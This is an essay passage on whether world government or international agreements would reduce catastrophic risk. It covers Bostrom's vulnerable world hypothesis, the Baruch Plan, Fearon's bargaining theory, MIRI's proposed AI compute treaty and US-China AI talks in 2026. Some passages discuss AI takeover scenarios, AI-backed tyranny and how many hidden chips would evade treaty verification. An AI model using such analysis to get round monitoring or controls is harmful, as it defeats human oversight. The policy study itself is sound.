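Fabre and colleagues did tell people about costs, though for a policy rather than a government. Their scheme would cap the world's carbon emissions, auction permits to companies and give every adult an equal share of the money. In 2023 they described it to 5,000 Americans and 3,000 people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain, explained that the typical person in their country would lose money, and asked whether they supported it. Support was 54 per cent among the Americans and 76 per cent among the Europeans.

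They also looked for signs that people expressed support only to seem generous. They asked respondents how many policies on a list they supported, but not which ones. Adding the scheme to the list raised the average count by about as much as its openly stated support predicted. When they asked people to sign a petition for the scheme, with the results going to their head of state's office, support was 7 points lower in Europe and not significantly different in America.

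Arguments against the scheme had more effect. In the second American survey, support was 11 points lower among people who first read a list of three advantages and six disadvantages. Asking people to think of arguments for and against the scheme lowered support by 7 points. About half of Americans still backed it, but a real campaign would last for months, and opponents could spend heavily on it.

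An earlier survey by the same team, of 40,680 people in 20 countries, suggests that cost also affects support. In rich countries, 84 per cent of those with a view supported dividing a global carbon budget into tradable national shares, but only 49 per cent supported a global carbon tax that paid everyone a basic income. Only the question about the tax specified how much people's expenses would rise. Some people may prefer a quota to a tax, though, so cost may not explain the whole gap.

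Proposals for political union have lost support in this way before. Early in 2005, polls showed about 60 per cent of French voters in favour of a constitution for the European Union. During the campaign, opponents linked it to unemployment and competition from cheaper workers, and in May 55 per cent voted against it.

If support for a democratic world government fell by 11 points everywhere, it would still average 58 per cent across the 17 countries, but it would no longer be a majority in Russia and would fall to about a third in the United States. Together, those two countries have more than four fifths of the world's nuclear warheads.

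## Whether a world-level agent would make dangerous technology safer

Someone who fears a world government might still accept one if new inventions would otherwise destroy civilisation. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

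His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
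- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

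### Four kinds of ruinous invention

| Type | Imagined example | Who does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want destruction |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation | States with a strong reason to attack |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Very many people, each adding a little |
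| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | People who believe the experiment is safe |

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery and some glass were enough to make one, and one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, about 8,000 people would want to destroy a city and be able to, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.

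An invention can also be ruinous if it is harder to use than that. Bostrom imagines a technique that takes five semi-skilled people a year of work. If it produced one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive its spread. But if it produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one team would be enough to destroy it.

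Even ordinary leaders would be tempted to launch a first strike if they could do it safely. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could be fairly sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack first for fear that the other was about to.

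Strangelets are far-fetched, but weapons scientists have made serious mistakes. In 1954, the American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. In 1942, scientists on the American bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of this and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, and a disaster would then have been partly a failure of coordination. He counts a disaster as type 0 only if people would have made the same mistake even when fully coordinated.

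### What global governance could stop

If states could launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation, a world authority could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could send its own inspectors to check. Bostrom suggests that it might keep some weapons itself in case a state tried to rebuild its arsenal. It could also make every country cut its emissions. Neither task requires it to watch individuals constantly. Governments can penalise polluters after they pollute, for example.

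If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would need policing that catches people before they act. To illustrate this, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He considers a price of about $140 per person a year, which comes to about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people, less than half of world military spending in 2023. Global governance would still matter, because any country that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter someone building a bomb.

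The effect on safety therefore depends on the world body's powers. Deudney's union for locking up warheads could prevent a safe first strike but would not find a bomb in someone's kitchen. Wendt's minimal world state would have the same limitation, since it leaves policing to its members. A body that could find such bombs would need the powers a totalitarian government would most want. Bostrom also admits that a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would satisfy his hypothesis. His argument supports a capacity to stop certain acts, but humanity need not be the agent that has it.

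Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes instead reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, and making a map that would show in advance where the dangerous technologies lie. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual, and thinks that even halving their number would reduce the danger from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. For example, if there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to destroy civilisation is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, then reducing them to 5,000 helps only if more than 5,000 are needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. The map looks more promising, because Bostrom also wants people to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, which they can do only if they can tell them apart beforehand.

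Bostrom argues for building the capacity to govern and police before anyone knows that it is needed, because treaties can take decades, while a laboratory might publish a result one day and a blogger might explain the next day how to kill millions with it. He accepts that a surveillance system on standby would also be dangerous, and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate. Like Deudney's several keys, this requirement would make it harder to act quickly, even though the purpose of building the system early is to allow quick action.

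### Three ways to lower the risk of extinction

Jebari and Adler make a related argument about human extinction, a worse outcome than the devastation Bostrom has in mind. They think a world system of governance, anything from a close union of states to a world state, would lower the risk of extinction in three ways.

A world-level agent would make war between great powers less likely. Jebari and Adler think that only such a war is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to cause an extinction-level nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sunlight and crops fail. They doubt that India and Pakistan could cause one with their present arsenals.

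A world system would also reduce arms competition, which is dangerous even in peacetime because states neglect safety when they rush. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox. In 1979 one of its plants accidentally released anthrax over Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty had no inspectors and did not end the competition.

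Finally, states would find it easier to cooperate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Distrust can also make a safety measure dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that unless states had institutions they trusted, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction, because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

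Part of this argument is true by definition, because Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as institutions that significantly reduce armed conflict between states, have accepted authority to settle disputes and greatly help states to cooperate. They still need to show that institutions people could build would have, and continue to have, these effects. To do so, they rely on Wendt, Deudney and liberal theorists, who each think that their preferred arrangement would be stable. Jebari and Adler also say that the size of the reduction is hard to predict.

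### Caring twenty times as much

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government would reduce the risk of extinction enough. As Jebari and Adler report his argument, a national government has a reason to care about the survival of its own citizens, and a world government would have a reason to care about everyone's. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a world government's reason to prevent extinction would be about 24 times as strong as the US government's. It would be only about six times as strong as the Chinese government's, since China has 17 per cent. Thorstad thinks a factor of about twenty should not reassure people who believe the risk is high.

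Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If unity permanently removed part of that risk and the rest stayed constant, the result over a thousand years would be:

| Share of the risk removed | Risk per century | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 84% |
| Half | 8.3% | 58% |
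| Nine tenths | 1.7% | 15% |
| Nineteen twentieths | 0.8% | 8% |

The last row shows the risk falling twentyfold, which is a generous assumption about a world government, because caring twenty times as much about a danger need not make it twenty times smaller. Such a fall would be an enormous gain for anybody alive now, but over 100,000 years even the lower risk would make catastrophe almost certain. Thorstad argues against people who think that preventing extinction has astronomical value because humanity could then flourish for far longer than that, and a twentyfold fall is too small to make such a long future likely.

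Jebari and Adler reply that unity would work mainly by changing states' situation, and only secondarily by making a government care more. The arms game in the section on the social contract supports them. If we multiply every payoff in the first table by twenty, each state still does better by arming. But a government that chose for both states would disarm them both, because their combined payoff is 6 points if both disarm, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

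This is a good reply about arms races, but it is weaker for dangers such as a supervolcano, where protection mainly requires somebody to spend money. Suppose a protective measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, spread evenly over its people. The American share of the benefit is $4.2 billion, so the United States would not pay for the measure alone, while a world government would. If the measure were worth $300 billion, the American share would be $12.6 billion, and the United States would have reason to pay for it on its own. Thorstad's calculation is roughly right here, and unity helps only when a measure is worth its cost to the world but not to any single country.

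### Futures that nobody chooses

Humanity could also survive but lose control of its direction. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which brought early farmers hunger and disease. He disagrees with the writer Jared Diamond, who has called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi says it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A few hunter-gatherers, such as those on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, escaped the competition because farmers could not reach them.

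He thinks that something similar could happen to digital minds, if they ever do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. They would be easy to copy and modify, so the versions that worked hardest would spread, and their goals could drift away from anything people had wanted. In an extreme case, they would stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

Assadi's three safeguards are a world government, strong coordination among many actors and a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of them, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail:

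P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If these probabilities were, to invent some figures, 70, 60 and 80 per cent, their product would be 33.6 per cent. The second and third figures have to be conditional because the failures may be connected. For example, states that have refused to unite may also be worse at coordinating. If coordination failed only 50 per cent of the time overall, using that figure instead of the conditional 60 per cent would give 28 per cent, which is too low.

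The calculation assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is false, the lower bound falls to about 27 per cent. Even so, an evolutionary future is hard to rule out. For three equally reliable safeguards to bring the original lower bound below 1 per cent, each would need a more than 78 per cent chance of being in place when the others had failed.

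The product is only a lower bound because a safeguard can exist without working. A world government might allow competition to continue, or it might break up. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

Using the formula's lower bound to argue for world government can overstate the benefit. If the chance of a world government rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the lower bound falls from about 34 to 24 per cent, an apparent gain of almost 10 points. But suppose that a world government has a one in four chance of failing to steer, while the other two safeguards always work. The full probability then falls from about 41 to 36.5 per cent, so the real gain is less than half as large.

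Assadi considers the objection that competition no longer seems so powerful. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them richer. He replies that technology now changes too quickly for competition to weed out such practices, but that it might do so if progress slowed. This is possible but very speculative. He also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, and he warns that working towards a world government makes global tyranny more likely. He suggests that promoting coordination may be the better option.

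### What would remain without rival states

Uniting states could end their rivalry, but people would still have accidents, misjudge risks, misuse technology and sometimes live under bad rulers. How much safer unification would make a particular technology depends on how much of its danger comes from rivalry between states.

The danger from nuclear weapons comes mostly from rivalry between states. Few states have them, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. Rivalry also contributes a good deal to the risk of accidents. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A government without nuclear-armed enemies would never have to make that judgement in a few minutes, but it would still have to guard any weapons it kept. Bostrom notes that at one point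 during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. A world state could also face an internal struggle of this kind.

Engineered pathogens would remain dangerous after states united. Rivalry between states produced the largest biological weapons programmes, including the one that caused the Sverdlovsk accident, but ordinary research can also go wrong. In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. Small groups are also a danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but hurt no one, apparently because it had used a harmless strain. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's underground. Japan's capable government, with its undisputed monopoly of force, did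 not stop the cult in time, and there is no obvious reason why a world state would have done better.

A world authority could add a minimum standard that applies everywhere. Bostrom points out that someone who cannot get dangerous material in one country can currently look for another with weaker rules. He suggests that laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own machines to make it. This would work well only if nearly every country took part, though a treaty might achieve that without a world government.

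Advanced AI combines both problems. Bostrom describes a race to build a superintelligent machine in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A world authority could remove this dilemma, but only if it could bind companies as well as governments, since two firms in the same country can race each other. Developers would then have more time for testing, but even a single world project could misjudge its system's safety, as the Castle Bravo scientists misjudged their bomb. Software is also much easier to copy than enriched uranium. If a dangerous system could run on ordinary computers, the authority would have to police individuals, as it would with easy nukes.

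AI could also make bad rulers harder to remove. Rulers today depend on police, soldiers and workers, who may refuse to obey. Bostrom imagines a ruler with an AI police force that can suppress any resistance and robots that can replace most workers. Such a ruler could kill much of the population without causing a revolt or wrecking the economy. Bostrom adds that the ruler would probably have less reason to do so, because the police force would keep the ruler in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to support everyone. This makes mass murder seem somewhat less likely, but the ruler could still be a tyrant, and under a world government no foreign state could intervene.

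## What stops states from deciding as one about a powerful technology

A world authority over a single technology would need far fewer powers than a world state. In 1946 the United States proposed such an authority for atomic energy, which would have let every country keep its army, taxes and laws. Governments argued about it for more than two years without agreeing. Their disputes over who must consent, who disarms first and how to catch cheats have returned with advanced AI, which is also changing much faster than states usually negotiate.

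### The Baruch Plan

The plan grew out of a State Department report of March 1946, written by a panel led by David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so if countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to guess what the managers intended. The panel therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Inspection would then be easier, because anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its soil, the other states would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs.

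Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the twelve countries of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan kept the Authority and added punishments for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto any punishment, but Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He said no country would give up a winning weapon without "more than words to reassure it", much as Hobbes had argued that covenants need force behind them.

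Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months. Each government would punish offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

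Both governments had good reasons for the order they preferred. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, perhaps nine of them. If it destroyed them first, it would have only the Soviet Union's promise to admit inspectors later. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. If the Soviet Union accepted control first, it would have to reveal its mines and factories and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs. In 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that the ban and the controls take effect together, but most other members thought the controls it offered were too weak.

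The veto probably mattered less than the argument about it suggested. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the March report, thought Baruch's language about punishment added nothing to the plan and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. Punishing a great power would mean war, and a voting rule could neither make other countries fight nor stop them. But the Soviet Union had reason to fear majority decisions, since only Poland reliably voted with it on the commission.

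At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it in June 1948. The first Soviet reactor had started up a few days before the commission voted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the episode for later technologies. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people fear a technology, but that this support can be fragile and cynical. It also finds that secrecy may do harm and that policymakers may improvise more than they follow a grand strategy. Even a better-designed offer might have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a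 bomb, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubted that a different American policy would have changed his mind.

### Everyone's consent

The calculation for the European Union's 27 governments, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, works for a body of any size. If *n* members must all agree, the chance that they do is 0.95ⁿ:

| Members who must all agree | Chance that they do |
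|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 193 | 0.00005 |

Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, independently of the others. If only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had to agree, about three quarters of proposals would pass. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, about one in 20,000 would pass. For an even chance of unanimity among the 193, each state would have to be 99.6 per cent likely to agree.

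However, states do not decide independently. They follow allies, copy neighbours and respond to the same events. Suppose that half the time there has been a recent disaster and each state is 99.9 per cent likely to agree, and that the rest of the time each is 90.1 per cent likely to agree. The average is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all 193 agree rises to about 41 per cent, nearly all of it from the times after a disaster. Negotiators also rewrite proposals to win over reluctant states. A unanimous treaty is therefore much more likely than it appears from the table, though it may not come until after a disaster.

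But a state can also hold out for concessions, as Slovakia did over sanctions on Russia, or block a negotiation for years. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, and since 2009 it has been unable to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, mainly because Pakistan objects. Pakistan fears that a ban on new production would leave it permanently behind India.

Governments have tried to get round such vetoes. When India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva in 1996, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, so each of them still has a veto. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

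Without such a clause, a majority can adopt a treaty that doesn't bind the states that matter most. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Trying to bind a powerful minority may also drive it away. In 1933 the assembly of the League of Nations voted 42 to 1 for a report rejecting Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, announced a month later that it was leaving the League, and kept Manchuria. Majority rule can also leave a body with contradictory policies, because of the discursive dilemma.

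If only a few countries can build a technology, agreement among them may be enough. Most companies building the most advanced AI systems are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover much of the field. On the assumptions in the table, they would agree 90 per cent of the time. But nearly 80 per cent of the world's people live elsewhere and would have no vote. More governments would also have to agree as the technology spread, which is a reason for the two to agree early.

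### Why rivals may reject a deal that would help both

The political scientist James Fearon offered a way to think about such failures in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach a peaceful settlement. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose states A and B are dividing the benefits of a technology worth 100 points, 10 a year for ten years. If they fought, A would win everything with probability 0.6, and whoever won, A would suffer losses of 10 points and B 15. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting, and B 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A between 50 and 75 points leaves both better off than a war would. This bargaining range is 25 points wide, which equals their combined losses from war. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance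 of winning is *p* and the losses to A and B are *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The same reasoning applies if the alternative to a deal is an expensive arms race.

One of Fearon's explanations is private information. Suppose B mistakenly thinks that A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning. B then expects 70 − 15 = 55 points from a war and offers A no more than 45, which A refuses. A could tell B that it is stronger than B thinks, but a weak state would say the same to get a better deal. A could prove its strength by revealing its weapon, but B might then learn to copy or counter the weapon. Fearon's examples include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders underestimated Japan's chances, and Japan could not reveal its military plans without weakening them.

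His other main explanation is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. Suppose again that both states know A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but that a breakthrough in B will cut this to 20 per cent after the first year, when 90 points will remain. B could then expect 72 − 15 = 57 points from a war, so it would never leave A more than 33. Even if B gives A everything in the first year, A can get at most 10 + 33 = 43 points from peace. A therefore attacks now, because it can expect 50 points from doing so.

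Both would prefer to divide the benefits 60 to 40 for all ten years, but B cannot credibly promise to keep to this division once it is stronger. If A's chance fell only to 50 per cent, peace could still give A as much as 70 points, so it would not need to attack. A large and sudden change in power may therefore prevent an agreement that a slow or modest one would allow. This makes a technology that could quickly give one state a decisive advantage especially hard to share.

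The 1946 dispute about who would disarm first had the same structure. Destroying its bombs would have reduced the United States' power to insist on inspection, and accepting inspection would have reduced the Soviet Union's chance of ever matching the Americans. States can try to manage this problem by disarming in small stages, so that neither side risks much at once. This works well for missiles that each side can count, but less well for knowledge, because a laboratory that has shown a rival how its system works cannot take the information back.

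Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, but he thought it less convincing because the side that gives up the prize can usually receive something else in return. States could share control of a superintelligent machine or what it produces, even though being first to build one may look like an indivisible prize. They would still need a reason to believe that whoever held the machine would go on sharing.

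Fearon treats each state as a single rational agent and sets aside leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer. A president might similarly reject a deal that would benefit the country for fear of losing votes. The theory explains how states can fail to agree even without such leaders, so removing them would not guarantee agreement.

### Checking what others do

Verification makes promises easier to believe, because a state can risk more if it expects to learn of a breach in time to respond. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed verification system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. Their agreement would start with a coalition led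 by the United States and China. It would stop the development of more capable general AI systems until people knew how to proceed safely, but would leave existing uses mostly alone.

The agreement would limit training, the stage at which developers adjust an AI system's internal settings by running huge numbers of calculations. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a new system, and they would need approval and monitoring to use between 10²² and 10²⁴. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3 in 2020, and outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit.

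Counting operations requires knowing where the chips are. Countries would have to locate their advanced AI chips and move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to declared sites. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed there and monitor their use. This resembles the Atomic Development Authority's approach because advanced chips, like uranium, come from a few places and are needed in large quantities to build the dangerous technology.

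Some rough arithmetic shows how accurate the count would have to be. Suppose that the world has 10 million H100-class chips, that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and that each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. If someone hid some of them and linked them together:

| Hidden chips | Share of all chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
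| 16 | 0.00016% | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 1% | 7 hours | 140 megawatts |

Sixteen chips are too slow to matter much, and 100,000 would use as much electricity as a large town, which would be hard to hide. The difficult case is around a thousand chips, which could fit in an ordinary building and break the limit in a month, so inspectors would have to account for all but about one chip in ten thousand. A single breach of this size would still produce a system far smaller than GPT-4. Its danger would depend on how much developers had learned to do with a given amount of computing.

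Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 6.4 × 10²⁵. The MIRI researchers would therefore also ban research that reduces the computing needed to train such systems or makes the agreement harder to verify. A technical body could lower the limits as methods improved.

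The ban on research is much harder to check than the limit on chips, since a new method may need only a few people and a small computer. The proposal relies on each country's intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. These could probably uncover a large secret programme, because many people would know about it, but a small group could work unnoticed for years. Inspections would also put commercial and military secrets at risk, as weapons inspections do.

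Its designers at MIRI think the agreement could prevent superintelligence if states adopted it now, but they admit that advances in AI or in how it is developed could make the agreement less effective, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist. Even with perfect verification, states would only learn that somebody had cheated. Like Baruch's plan, the agreement would then rely on its members to act, and if the cheat were the United States or China, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders.

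### Treaties and the pace of AI

Major arms treaties have usually taken years to negotiate and bring into force:

| Treaty | Formal talks began | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | 1963 | 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1970 | 4½ years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 | 1988 | 6½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | 17 years |
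| New START | 2009 | 2011 | 2 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | Not in force | Almost 33 years so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, since governments often discuss an idea for years before starting formal talks. New START was quick partly because it replaced an earlier treaty between the same two countries.

AI has changed a great deal in the past two years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time at about four months on a stricter measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate. At the four-month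 rate, the length would grow 64-fold in the two years that New START took, and more than 30,000-fold in five years.

Extrapolating a trend for that long is unreliable, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Most of the tasks also involve software, so they may say little about other work. Even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, AI systems would be able to do tasks 32 times as long by the end of a five-year negotiation as they could at the start. Negotiators could agree on a rule that no longer covered the main danger.

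Governments can act faster when they want to. After the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, countries negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that came into force that October. It was easy to agree on because it required them only to warn one another, not to give up any reactors. Negotiating the Partial Test Ban took five years, but the last round took less than two weeks, in the summer after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty left out underground tests, whose verification had been the main dispute.

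States can also pause work on a technology while they negotiate. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all suspended nuclear tests from November 1958, without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed them in September 1961. A similar pause in AI development would slow the technology and give negotiators time, but each side would have to trust that the others had stopped, because training runs, unlike nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, are not easy to detect. A treaty can let its members update its limits by majority vote, as the Montreal Protocol does, but this raises the problem of consent again, because a state could be bound by limits it voted against.

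### AI diplomacy in December 2026

Several international AI arrangements began or developed in 2025 and 2026. None can make a decision that binds states and then enforce it:

| Arrangement | Can it decide? | Can it enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No, it only advises | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No, governments exchange views | No |
| US–China AI dialogue | Only what both governments accept | No |
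| US–China channel for AI incidents | No, it is for passing on warnings | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI | It states a shared position | No known means |
| White House accord with AI companies | Companies accept commitments | No, it is voluntary |
| Developers' calls to slow down | Each company decides for itself | Only over its own staff and systems |

The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, over American objections. They serve as individuals and write a yearly report on the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Assembly also planned a Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and a second in New York in 2027, with the chairs writing a summary of each. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military uses. Both may help governments agree on the facts, which would reduce Fearon's information problem, but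 the scientists cannot tell governments what a rival is doing in a secret laboratory.

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements differed slightly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November, while the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) said "by November" and called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

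Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and leader of the American side, described modest aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. He also wanted a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, the channel is for sharing information and doesn't restrain either government, which may be why the two could agree to it quickly.

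It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described it as due that month. As of 3 December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had taken place or been postponed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*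 (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

The understanding could still be useful. It goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If a person approves a strike seconds after a machine recommends it, that might satisfy the rule without making the decision any safer. An outsider could not easily tell whether a person had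 made the decision.

The most enforceable government measure that month was a US restriction on China's access to advanced AI chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its existing limits, including those on chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad, The Straits Times reports. Such controls involve tracking chips, so they could later help to verify an agreement. For now, they give China a reason to build its own supply, which would make the world's chips harder to count.

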